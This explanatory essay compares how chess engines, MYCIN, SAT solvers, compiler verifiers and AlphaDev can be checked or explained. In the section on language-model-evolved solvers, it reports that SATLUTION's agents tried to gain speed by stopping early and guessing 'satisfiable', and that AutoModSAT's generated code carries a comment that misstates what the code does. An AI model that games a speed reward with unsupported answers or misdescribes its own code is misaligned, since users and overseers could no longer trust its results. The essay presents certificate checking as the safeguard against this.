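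Developers still add chess knowledge to Stockfish, but they now add it to the network's inputs, though in September 2023 they put back a bare count of material to save time during search. Stockfish 16.1, released the following year, added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. A larger change came in November 2025, when the developers gave the network threat inputs, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second. The old table also had a row for threats, with fixed bonuses for each kind. An engineer can now see that a particular threat is among the inputs, but the score doesn't contain a separate amount for it.

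The source of the training scores has also changed. Stockfish's developers trained Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that taught itself by playing. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong Leela network. The scores therefore no longer come from Stockfish's own searches, which once used the handwritten terms.

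### The reasons that rules leave out

The users who missed the old terms could read them, but the numbers in them were no better justified than LLVM's threshold of 225. The developers describe the terms as "handcrafted by experts, tested and tuned using fishtest", a system in which volunteers' computers play thousands of games between two versions of Stockfish. A developer who believed that a rook on an open file should be worth 50 points instead of 48 could submit the change and see whether the new version won more often. Usually the only available justification for 48 was that the program had played well with that number. That result also depended on all the other terms, since a mobility bonus already rewards some of what makes an open file useful.

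Fitting weights to results was not new either. The archived notes *DT eval tune* describe a program that used about 868 grandmaster games to adjust the evaluation of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. The program's developers last used it in the summer of 1988. People chose the features, and a small design search helped choose the weights.

Playing two versions of the engine against each other is a way to audit the rule, and it works just as well for a network. The 60,000 games of August 2020 were better evidence for using the network than any chess principle was for the number 48. The names in the old table were still useful because they let a player see which consideration a number was supposed to represent, and so raise a specific objection to it.

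Even then, the reason for the consideration was missing. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes the same gap in MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that identified likely causes of infections and recommended drugs. MYCIN contained rules that doctors had supplied, and its designers wanted it to explain itself. Clancey discovered how little it could explain while trying to teach medical students with the same rules.

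When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing "WHY" again showed the next rule in the chain. In Clancey's example, the program asks whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences. The chain leads to a rule about bacterial meningitis, which counts steroid treatment as evidence for E. coli (with a strength of 0.4) and two other bacteria. The explanation was faithful because MYCIN did use those rules. But the program had no record of why the last rule holds, which is that steroids weaken the immune response and so allow bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection.

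The order of MYCIN's questions was even less informative. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It had no medical reason to raise alcoholism before steroids, though a student might have looked for one.

Clancey's best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows to break the rule when an infection might kill the child. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. The reasoning behind a rule was the same in every ordinary case, so experts had stopped going through it.

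The bonus for a rook on an open file has the same weakness. Its rationale is that pawns block rooks from moving along files, but the code checks only for pawns. The rook earns its 48 points even if enemy pieces guard every square it could use on that file. A player who knows the rationale would ignore the bonus there, but the program needs its other terms or search to correct the score.

The rationale for a rule doesn't determine its numbers, however. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls the age limit in the tetracycline rule as 7 instead of 8, and the argument about teeth fits either. By then Clancey had come to see such background as a rationale that people supply afterwards, which helps others understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it, rather than as proof that the rule is correct. The argument from how rooks move is a rationale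 of this kind. It makes the bonus sensible, but programmers could find out whether it made the program stronger only by playing games.

### What a user can still read

Stockfish still prints its principal variation, and the moves are no harder to follow than they were before the evaluation was replaced. A participant in Soszynski's thread compared two programs with the same search, one using the evaluation from before the removal and the other using only the network. In one test position, White is a bishop and two pawns behind. The older version recommended winning back a knight with the queen and scored the result at −2.85, a decisive advantage for Black. The newer version recommended offering a rook instead and scored the position as exactly level.

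A player can see the reason for the score of 0.00 in the newer version's 15-move line, which ends with White's queen giving check from d8 and f6 while the black king moves between g7 and g8, so the position repeats and the game is drawn. This explains the score better than any list of terms. But in the line Black answers the rook move by advancing a pawn, and a reader who wonders what happens if Black takes the rook instead has to use the program to find out. The participant also chose the position to show the improvement, so we can't tell from it how often such lines are convincing.

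In quiet positions, the principal variation may run for 20 moves without winning anything and end with a small score. The user can learn more by removing a piece and seeing how the score changes. Chess teachers have long used this as a mental exercise. For several years, Stockfish's "eval" command automated it by evaluating the position without each piece in turn and printing the difference as that piece's value. The developers dropped these estimates in April 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026).

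Removing pieces one at a time can give odd results when one piece can do another's job. In an invented example, White has two rooks against a bare king and a 98 per cent chance of winning. With one rook the chance is 96 per cent, and with none it is 50 per cent, the value that stands for a draw. Removing either rook lowers the chance by only 2 points, so by this measure the rooks are worth 4 points together, although they actually add 48.

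SHAP, a method from machine learning based on the theory of cooperative games, divides the credit differently. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applies it to Stockfish 17.1. The method first converts the program's score into a winning probability for White, so that an advantage of one pawn becomes about 59 per cent. For a position with n pieces besides the kings, the value of piece i is then:

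φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S is any selection of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in it, and f is White's winning probability when only those pieces and the kings are on the board. The formula averages the change that piece i makes over every possible order of adding the pieces to a board with only the kings. In the invented example, a rook adds 46 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each rook is worth 24. The starting value of 50 plus the values of the two rooks equals exactly 98.

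Spinnato's examples agree with what a chess teacher might say. A black rook hemmed in by pawns counts for 0.32 towards Black's chances, while White's free rook counts for 0.56. In another position, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate. The method can also be used to compare programs. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish values a white rook on f6 well above the black queen, while Leela values the two about equally.

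These values are averages over boards that mostly could not arise in the game, so they don't give the effect of removing a piece. In the example above, a rook has a value of 24, but removing it lowers the evaluation by 2. When an imaginary board is illegal, the method gives the move to the other side or, if the board is still illegal, counts it as a draw. The number of selections doubles with each piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, for which the calculation takes around five minutes on a laptop. The starting position has 30 such pieces and more than a billion selections. Nobody has yet tested in a controlled study whether the values help people learn.

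The piece values also explain the score but not the choice of move, and they don't show how the network computed the score. The kings get no value because the program can't evaluate a board without them. Spinnato shows this with a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, in which the best move was a quiet white king move to g1.

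## Checking a SAT solver's answer without understanding the solver

Users can check a SAT solver's answer, as they can check a sum, so they can accept it without knowing why the solver took any of the steps that led to it. Nobody can check in this way that a quiet king move in chess was the best one on the board.

The conditions in a SAT problem take the form of clauses. A clause joins variables or their opposites with "or", as in (a or not b), and a solution has to make every clause true. The following three clauses have a solution:

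(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c)

If a and c are true, all three clauses hold, whatever the value of b. When a solver answers "satisfiable", it prints an assignment like this one, and anyone can check it against each clause. Adding a fourth clause, (not a or not c), makes the problem unsatisfiable, and no single assignment can show that. A reader could try all eight combinations of values for three variables, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

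"Unsatisfiable" is often the answer that matters. Engineers who verify a circuit write clauses describing an input that makes it fail, so "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists. A buggy solver could give the same answer because it missed such an input. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) points out that short proofs of unsatisfiability are unlikely to exist in the worst case. In practice, solvers log the clauses they derive, and a separate program checks the log.

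### Guessing, propagating and learning

Most leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which repeats three steps:

1. The solver applies unit propagation. If every entry in a clause but one is false, the remaining entry must be true. Setting it can settle further clauses in the same way.
2. If this leaves a clause with only false entries, the solver has found a conflict. It traces which clauses led there, combines them into a new clause that it adds to the list, and takes back some of its guesses.
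3. If there is no conflict, the solver guesses a value for one of the remaining variables and goes back to propagation.

The search ends with "satisfiable" when every variable has a value and no clause is false. It ends with "unsatisfiable" when a conflict occurs and the solver has no guesses left to undo.

In the example with four clauses, propagation can't set any variable at first, because every clause has two open entries. Suppose the solver guesses that a is false. Then (a or b) requires b to be true and (a or not b) requires it to be false, which is a conflict. Whatever value b has, it satisfies only one of these two clauses, so a has to satisfy the other. The solver therefore learns the clause (a) and takes back its guess. Propagation now sets a to true, after which (not a or c) requires c to be true and (not a or not c) requires it to be false. This time the conflict doesn't depend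 on any guess, so the problem is unsatisfiable.

Which variable to guess next is a matter of heuristics, and the best-known rule is VSIDS (Variable State Independent Decaying Sum), which the developers of the solver Chaff introduced in 2001. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) describes the version in the first release of MiniSat, a widely copied solver. Every variable starts with a score of 0, and after each conflict the solver calculates:

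new score = d × old score + (1 if the variable is in the learned clause, otherwise 0)

The solver then guesses the unset variable with the highest score. Each new conflict multiplies the existing scores by d, a constant between 0 and 1, so old conflicts gradually lose their influence. Suppose x was in five learned clauses in a row but not in the latest one, and y was only in the latest. If d is 0.8, x scores 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 2.69 and y scores 1, so the solver picks x. If d is 0.5, x scores only 0.97 and the solver picks y. When d is 0.5 or below, the variables in the latest clause always come first, so the rule amounts to moving them to the front of a queue.

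Anyone can follow this calculation, but it doesn't explain what makes a variable important. *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers* (2015) gives part of the explanation. In many practical problems, the variables form communities, which are groups closely connected by shared clauses. The researchers found that VSIDS overwhelmingly picks bridge variables, which connect one community to another. This surprised them, because VSIDS was invented more than ten years before the discovery that communities affect solvers' performance. They used their findings to design a variant that solved more problems than one of the best-known versions of VSIDS.

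That is some evidence that communities matter, but a user can't tell from it how well the rule will work on a given problem or which value of d to choose. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, kept their solver's default of 0.8 throughout a very large calculation, though they observed that a value between 0.95 and 0.99 would have been faster.

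### Checking a proof of two lines

The solver's proof is the list of clauses it learned, in order. It ends with the empty clause, which has no entries and so can never be true. In the example, the whole proof is (a) followed by the empty clause.

The checker tests each line by assuming that its clause is false and applying unit propagation. If that leads to a conflict, the clause must follow from the ones before it. For the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. The clause (a or b) then requires b to be true, but (a or not b) requires it to be false, so the checker adds (a) to its list. The second line is the empty clause, which is already false, so the checker needs no assumption. The clause (a) makes a true, and the last two original clauses then require c to be both true and false. The four original clauses therefore have no solution.

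The checker never guesses, so it doesn't need VSIDS or any of the solver's other heuristics. The proof also doesn't record why the solver began with a. If the solver had first guessed that b was true, propagation would have set a and then c to true, causing a conflict at (not a or not c). The solver would have learned (not a), and the proof would have been (not a) followed by the empty clause. The same checker accepts that proof too.

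### DRAT, LRAT and verified checkers

Real solvers do two things that a plain list of learned clauses can't record. They delete most of the clauses they learn, because a long list slows down propagation, and they simplify problems in ways that go beyond logical deduction. The DRAT format can record both. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) explains that the checker deletes a clause when it reads a line beginning with "d". Once the solver in the example has learned (a), it can delete (a or b) and (a or not b), since both are satisfied whenever a is true.

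DRAT also lets a solver add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as the addition can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. Suppose some clauses contain a but none contains "not a". Setting a to true can't violate any clause, so the solver may add (a), even if the problem also has solutions in which a is false. More generally, a solver may add a clause C containing a if, for every clause D that contains "not a", the checker can confirm by unit propagation that C joined to the rest of D follows from the list. Any solution that violates C can then be repaired by switching a to true.

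A DRAT file doesn't list which earlier clauses justify a new one, so the checker has to look for them. LRAT adds this information. The table shows the contents of an LRAT proof of the example.

| Number | Clause | Justified by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | given |
| 2 | a or not b | given |
| 3 | not a or c | given |
| 4 | not a or not c | given |
| 5 | a | 1, 2 |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 |

The order of the numbers in the last column matters. For line 6, the checker sets a to true because of clause 5, sets c to true because of clause 3, and finds that clause 4 is false.

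Cruz-Filipe and colleagues showed how much work these references save. They designed GRIT, a similar format that lacks DRAT's additional kind of step, and wrote a complete checker for it in 25 lines of Python. A faster version in C checked 280 proofs from competition problems in 14 minutes. The standard DRAT checker, drat-trim, took about 30 hours on the same problems. The 14 minutes don't include finding the references, which the researchers did beforehand with a modified drat-trim.

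Even a short checker can contain a mistake, so Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote another version in Coq, a system for writing programs together with formal proofs about them. They proved that if this checker accepts, the problem has no solution, whatever the proof file contains. Wrong references in the file can at worst make the checker reject a correct answer. The verified checker finished 260 of the 280 proofs within its time limit. Including the preparation, it took about 2.8 times as long as drat-trim. Users still have to trust Coq, the translation of the checker into an executable program, and the translation of the original question into clauses.

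### What the competition demands

The SAT Competition, where developers compare their solvers, has required certificates in its tracks for unsatisfiable problems since 2013, and in 2020 it required them from everyone in the main track. By then the organisers had dropped a more detailed kind of proof that spells out every combination of two clauses. No recent entrant had wanted to supply one, because such proofs were complicated to produce and took up too much space. DRAT proofs can be huge too, and a few exceeded the 100-gigabyte storage limit in 2014. The organisers later accepted a binary version that takes about a third of the space.

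*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) describes how strict the rules had become. A solver had 5,000 seconds per problem and the checker had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. The organisers disqualified any solver that printed a wrong assignment or answered "unsatisfiable" for a problem known to have a solution. The paper reports that checking takes roughly as long as solving, and much less time with LRAT. Memory was a harder limit that year because the new computers had 30 gigabytes instead of 128, and some large proofs caused trouble.

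SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lets main-track entrants choose among several proof-checking routes, each ending in a verified checker. One route uses VeriPB, whose proofs consist of inequalities about variables that are 0 or 1, which make counting easy. Suppose three pigeons each need a hole, but there are only two holes and no two pigeons may share. For one hole, let p, q and r be 1 if the first, second or third pigeon is in it, and 0 otherwise. Since pigeons can't share, p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2(p + q + r) ≤ 3, and since p + q + r is a whole number, it is at most 1. The two holes therefore hold at most two pigeons, which contradicts the requirement that all three have a hole.

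These rules state the proof requirement only for the main track, where solvers run sequentially. In the parallel track a solver uses 32 processor cores, and the 2026 results suggest that full checking still reduces performance there. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group behind the solver Mallob, states that the winning version of Mallob solved 300 problems within 1,000 seconds each. The runner-up solved 282. The group also entered a version that checked its proofs while it ran, and describes its performance as "significantly weaker" but gives no count. That version also used a different solver on the individual cores, CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so checking may not account for the whole gap.

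Proofs are awkward for parallel solvers because the cores exchange learned clauses, so one core's proof depends on work done by others. In 2026, members of the same group presented PalRUP, a format that lets the cores write and check their parts of the proof in parallel.

### Solvers that language models rewrite

Each answer comes with its own evidence, so developers can let an automated search change the solver in ways they don't fully understand. Yu and colleagues relied on this in SATLUTION, whose agents evolved a solver that beat the 2025 competition winner.

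Before SATLUTION scores a new version of the solver, that version has to compile and answer 115 very simple problems correctly. SATLUTION then tests it on a larger set of problems with known answers. The system checks every assignment by substitution and every proof of unsatisfiability with a DRAT checker. Over the whole run, it discarded four versions that failed functional or proof validation, 11 that crashed on some problems, and nine that were much slower than before.

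In an earlier trial, Yu and colleagues let the agents work for 20 rounds without human-written rules. Seven rounds failed, and eight produced significantly slower solvers. One way the agents tried to save time was to stop early and predict that a problem was satisfiable. A search that rewarded only speed would have favoured such a solver, but a check that requires an assignment or a proof rejects an unsupported guess.

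The validation covers only test problems, so it can't show that a version will be right on all others. But a user who requires a proof with each answer doesn't have to rely on the tests. The reasons for the solver's speed are much less certain. The agents had to write down a hypothesis for each version before testing it, which left an unusually complete record of what they intended. But they added more than 10,000 lines of code over the run, and the changes became so entangled that Yu and colleagues found it difficult to isolate the effect of any one. People also had to help with wrong answers and memory errors, and in the later stages they steered the agents' choice of ideas.

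A smaller project makes the individual changes easier to examine. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) divided a solver based on MiniSat into parts and had a language model propose replacements for seven functions. Their system, AutoModSAT, made 50 attempts for each of 11 groups of problems and kept the changes that helped. It discarded any solver that printed a wrong assignment or a proof that drat-trim rejected.

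The score was the average time per problem, counting each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds, so lower is better. On average, AutoModSAT improved on the original solver by 40 per cent and on Kissat and CaDiCaL, two of the strongest handwritten solvers, by more than 30 per cent. The table gives results for four of the groups and includes a version of Kissat whose settings another program had tuned for the same problems.

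| Problems | Original solver | AutoModSAT | Tuned Kissat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register allocation | 7,149 | 1,178 | 6,303 |
| Industrial circuit checks | 830 | 375 | 419 |
| Knight's tours | 8,766 | 7,830 | 8,521 |
| Zamkeller puzzles | 3,473 | 2,053 | 488 |

AutoModSAT searched separately for each group of problems, and its heuristics carried over well only to similar problems. On the Zamkeller puzzles, it did worse than Kissat with one simplification option turned off. That change lowered Kissat's score from 2,230 to 496, but AutoModSAT had no access to such an option.

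The new heuristics are short pieces of ordinary code. One changes VSIDS so that a variable gains more points when more guesses are in force, with twice as many points at ten guesses as at none. Another changes restarts, in which a solver takes back guesses but keeps the clauses it has learned. The original function always took back every guess. The new one counts how many separate guesses the entries of each recent learned clause depend on, and keeps a fast and a slow running average of that count. If the fast average is more than 20 per cent above the slow one, the solver takes back all its guesses. If it is above by a smaller margin, the solver keeps half of them. Otherwise, it takes back only the last.

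Sun and colleagues warn that the constants in this function are simply what the language model produced and "lack interpretability". The comments in the code also call for caution. The one for the middle case reads "Keep some learned clauses", but the line below it keeps half of the guesses and doesn't affect the learned clauses. An engineer who relied on the comment would misunderstand the rule, but this couldn't produce a wrong answer because the solver's proofs don't depend on when it restarts.

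### Whether a proof explains the answer

A certificate can settle a question without explaining why the answer is true. A famous example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². Heule and colleagues studied whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

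Each number becomes a variable that is true for red, and each triple becomes two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are (x₃ or x₄ or x₅), which rules out colouring all three blue, and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅), which rules out colouring all three red. A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that no colouring works for the first 7,825 took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores. The DRAT proof filled almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked it in about 16,000 hours and published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild the proof. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed the result with their verified checker, which took 2,608 days of processor time.

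Much of the speed came from a heuristic for splitting the problem into a million pieces. Heule and colleagues adjusted three of its constants by hand, to 8, 550 and 25. The best values for random problems of a similar form are 0.1, 25 and 3.3. Heule and colleagues estimate that the default heuristic would have needed about 300,000 hours. Their only argument for the new values, which they call "magic", is that they worked. Accepting the theorem doesn't require a better argument, because badly chosen constants would have delayed the proof without making it less valid.

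The proof is nearly useless as an explanation. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. But they found part of a reason by studying the colourings of the first 7,824 numbers. Swapping red and blue doesn't affect whether a colouring is valid, so they fixed 2,520 as red. After that, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are red, and 625 and 7,800 are blue. So 7,825 can't be red, because 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², and it can't be blue, because 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

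Anyone with a calculator can follow this argument, but it doesn't explain why those four numbers must have those colours. For that, the reader has to go back to the computer. Heule and colleagues don't know whether the enormous list of cases can be replaced by a proof that people can read.

In other problems a short reason exists, but the solver's proof obscures it. Seven pigeons don't fit into six holes because seven is more than six. When CaDiCaL proves this by combining clauses two at a time, the proof has 14,320 steps. *How to discover short, shorter, and the shortest proofs of unsatisfiability* (Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof with 10,420. Its program tries different sets of derived clauses, uses CaDiCaL to complete the proof from each, and keeps the shortest result. Cutting the proof by 27 per cent is useful, but it doesn't help a reader see the counting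 argument. VeriPB's inequalities can express that argument, so the language of a proof may matter more to a reader than its length.

Sidorov and colleagues shortened CaDiCaL's proofs for problems from the 2002 competition that solvers had proved unsatisfiable within 15 seconds. The proofs typically shrank by 30 to 65 per cent, and in 14 cases by a factor of ten or more. The shortening program began to run out of memory when the original proof had about a million steps. The triples proof is far longer and would still be unreadable at half its length.

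Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues changed the form of the proof instead in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025). They used a constraint solver, which accepts rules such as "all numbers in this row differ" as well as simple clauses. A step in the solver's proof may derive something like "x is not 3 or y is not 2", and may mention variables that the solver added internally. An explanation step should use a few of the user's own rules to establish a plain fact, such as that a particular Sudoku cell must contain a 4.

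Their method removes the steps that mention added variables and connects later steps directly to the reasons for the removed ones. It then replaces the solver's internal constraints with the user's rules, drops steps that nothing depends on, and removes intermediate results about more than one variable. Finally, it can look for a smaller set of reasons for each remaining step. The researchers tested this on 100 impossible Sudokus, 100 impossible factory schedules and 102 small models, most of which contained a deliberate mistake.

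Even the slowest version was at least ten times as fast as the best earlier method, which builds an explanation from scratch. On the small models, the earlier method ran out of time or memory in 29 cases. For the factory schedules, the version that gave the simplest explanations needed 2.2 steps on average, compared with 2.1 for the earlier method. For Sudokus, the new explanations had 63 steps on average instead of 37, and the hardest step in each used 3.4 rules on average instead of 1.2.

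Bleukx and colleagues judged the explanations by these counts, which are at best a rough guide to whether a person would understand them. The explanations show why a Sudoku has no solution, but not how the solver worked. The conversion removes many of the clauses the solver learned, and the result does not show why the solver guessed one cell before another. The method can also fail to simplify the proof. If every intermediate result involves several variables, the conversion removes all of these results and leaves a single step from a set of the user's rules to a contradiction. Bleukx and colleagues consider this unlikely, but such an explanation would show which rules conflict without showing how.

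## Proving compiler changes correct and judging whether they pay

Compiler engineers separate legality, meaning whether the compiler may make a change, from profitability, meaning whether the change is worth making, because a correct change can still make the program larger or slower. They can sometimes prove legality for every possible input. Profitability depends on the machine, the data and what the user wants, so the evidence for it is mainly measurements. A proof of correctness therefore answers less of a compiler user's question than a proof of unsatisfiability does for the user of a SAT solver, who needs nothing further.

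### Inlining a function with a single caller

Suppose a function named "load" contains a loop that reads records from a file and calls a function named "report" whenever a record is damaged. No other code calls "report". The function "load" takes up 400 bytes, including 15 for the call, and "report" takes up 120.

Replacing the call with the body of "report" is legal if the program still does what its source code requires. A faulty compiler could break the program by confusing a variable in one function with a variable of the same name in the other. The compiler may then delete the original function, but only if no code in another file can call it.

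The program shrinks from 520 bytes to 505 if the original is deleted and grows to 625 if it has to stay, but the change is correct either way.

Making the program smaller can also make it slower. Damaged records are rare, so removing the call saves almost no time. But "load" is now 105 bytes longer, and the loop may no longer fit in the small, fast memory from which the processor reads instructions, which would slow the program. By contrast, copying a short function into fifty busy loops that call it saves time but may add a lot of code.

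### Superoptimisers

An ordinary compiler improves code by applying one rule after another. A superoptimiser instead searches through possible programs for the best one that does the same job. According to *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012), Massalin's original superoptimiser of 1987 listed sequences of instructions in order of length and returned the first that gave the same results as the original program on a set of test inputs. Massalin reported sequences of up to 12 instructions, but had to restrict the search to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction, while a modern 64-bit PC processor has nearly 400. The tests also didn't prove that the two programs were equivalent, since programs can agree on every test input and differ on others.

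Schkufza and colleagues gave up listing every program. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and gives each version a cost:

cost = incorrectness + expected running time

Incorrectness is the number of wrong output bits across all the test inputs, plus penalties for crashes and similar faults. If the right output is 12 (1100 in binary) and the program produces 8 (1000), one bit is wrong. An almost correct program therefore scores better than one with many wrong bits, which guides the search toward correct programs.

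STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, STOKE accepts it with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a constant. With β = 0.1, it accepts an increase of 10 about 37 per cent of the time and an increase of 50 less than 1 per cent of the time. Accepting some increases helps the search move on from a program that no single change improves.

The tests only guide the search. A separate program, the validator, then tries to prove that the most promising candidates match the original on all inputs. Using it at every step would be too slow, because it completed well under 100 proofs per second on the researchers' examples. STOKE handles only code without loops.

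One of those examples was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. STOKE found a version with 11 instructions, 16 fewer than the compiler gcc produced, that ran 1.6 times as fast. Gcc's code built the product from four smaller multiplications, while STOKE's used one instruction for the whole multiplication. Another instruction copies a value onto itself, and its purpose is clear only if one knows that this also sets the upper half of the register to zero. A reader can work out why each line is there, even though no such reasoning guided the search. Schkufza and colleagues believed the routine was the fastest possible, but the validator had proved only that it was correct.

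### Checking each run of a compiler

Researchers can also check an ordinary compiler's work without examining the compiler, using translation validation, which compares a piece of code before and after the compiler changes it. The alternative is to prove the compiler itself correct once and for all, as researchers have done for the C compiler CompCert. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) considered such a proof impractical for LLVM's 2.6 million lines of C++, so they built Alive2, a tool that checks individual changes.

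For every input, optimised code may do only what the original code was allowed to do, a one-way relation called refinement. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, gives the example of a function that divides x by y. LLVM leaves division by zero undefined, so any behaviour is acceptable in that case. An optimised version may return 8888 when y is 0, as long as it returns x divided by y otherwise. The reverse change is illegal because it replaces a defined result with an undefined one.

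Alive2 turns both versions into formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that extends SAT solving to arithmetic and other kinds of data. Z3 looks for an input on which the new version does something the old one doesn't allow. If it finds one, the engineer gets a counterexample, such as y = 0. If it shows that none exists, the change is correct within the limits of the check. Unlike a SAT Competition checker, Alive2 relies on Z3's answer without a certificate. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make Z3 give wrong answers.

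The researchers ran Alive2 on LLVM's tests, which include about 36,000 functions for this kind of change. LLVM normally passes these tests, but Alive2 found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail. The researchers reported 47 bugs, and developers had fixed 28 by publication. The tests had missed these bugs because they mostly check the form of the output. For instance, a test might confirm that LLVM has replaced a division with a shift without confirming that the shift gives the right result.

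Some of the trouble came from the standard used to judge correctness. LLVM has an instruction called "select", which picks one of two values depending on a condition, and a marker called "poison" for results that have no meaning. The official specification was vague about how select should treat poison. At least five interpretations were possible, and different parts of LLVM assumed different ones. Nobody can prove a change legal while the instruction's meaning is unsettled, so the researchers first had to help the developers agree on it.

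A typical error was to replace "if x then y, otherwise false" with the seemingly equivalent "x and y". When x is false and y is poison, the original gives false but the replacement gives poison.

Alive2 checks much less of a real application. Lopes and colleagues compiled SQLite, a database program of 141,000 lines, and compared about 12,200 pairs of functions that the compiler had changed. Alive2 proved 2,314 changes correct, or 19 per cent, and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on about 2,200 pairs, and 7,543 contained something it didn't support. It proved about a third of the changes correct for gzip, a compression program. Raising the time limit for Z3 from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5 per cent.

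The tool also follows loops for only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss an error that appears later. The researchers tested it on 36 bugs reported by other people, and it found 29. One of the seven it missed needed a loop to run about 65,000 times.

Alive2 compares one function with its later version and doesn't look across functions. Lopes and Regehr state that it therefore cannot analyse inlining, so it can't check whether the compiler copied "report" into "load" correctly. LLVM's users depend instead on people having written and tested the inlining code well.

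### The sorting routines that AlphaDev found

By 2023, a library used by millions of people contained code found by automated search. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues had trained a system called AlphaDev to write short routines that sort three, four or five numbers (*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Larger sorting programs call such routines repeatedly. They framed the task as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. As in AlphaGo, a neural network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. The reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and on how short or fast it is.

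AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Its routine for four numbers equalled the human 28, and its routine for five had 42 instead of 46. The researchers also tried random changes of the kind STOKE makes. Starting from nothing, that method examined up to 31 trillion programs and did worse than AlphaDev, which examined at most 12 million. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on these three tasks.

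Testing can prove sorting routines this small correct. They only move and compare numbers, so their behavior depends only on the numbers' relative order. Three numbers can stand in 13 different orders, counting ties, and a routine that passes a test for each order will sort any three numbers. Eight numbers can stand in 545,835 orders.

A well-known theorem reduces the testing needed for programs that only compare two numbers and swap them when they are in the wrong order. Such a program sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones, which takes 256 tests for eight numbers. The theorem doesn't cover AlphaDev's programs, because their instructions compare and move numbers separately. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that testing on zeros and ones is enough if the program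 moves numbers only under certain conditions, and used this shortcut to search for longer routines.

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, state that testing a sorting routine on every order of n different numbers (six tests for n = 3) is enough to show that it is correct. This is wrong when numbers can be equal. Suppose a routine for two numbers has a spare slot that starts at 0. If the first number is smaller, the routine copies it to the spare slot. If the first is larger, the routine copies the second to the spare slot, then copies the first into the second's place. Finally, it copies the spare slot into first place. This sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly but turns 5, 5 into 0, 5. The three-number routine that Ullrich and Hack print does handle ties, but their argument doesn't prove it.

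People could explain part of AlphaDev's result afterwards. The usual routine for sorting three numbers computes the smallest of A, B and C, even though an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. Computing the smaller of A and B is therefore enough, which saves one instruction. A reader can check this reasoning without running the routine.

The claims about length and speed were less secure. Mankowitz and colleagues reported proving by exhaustive search that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Within weeks, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, one with 14 instructions that uses a loop and one with 15 that looks up positions in a small table. The exhaustive search had presumably covered only the kinds of instruction that AlphaDev could use. Ullrich and Hack searched with a similar restriction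 and found a minimum of 11 instructions, or 17 with the three that read the numbers and the three that write them back. They also proved a minimum of 20 for four numbers, which matches AlphaDev's 28 once the eight instructions for reading and writing are added.

Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In Neri's measurements, AlphaDev's routine took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long as this version, depending on the compiler and processor. The 13 tests still established that AlphaDev's routine sorted correctly, but whether it was faster depended on the code it was compared with.

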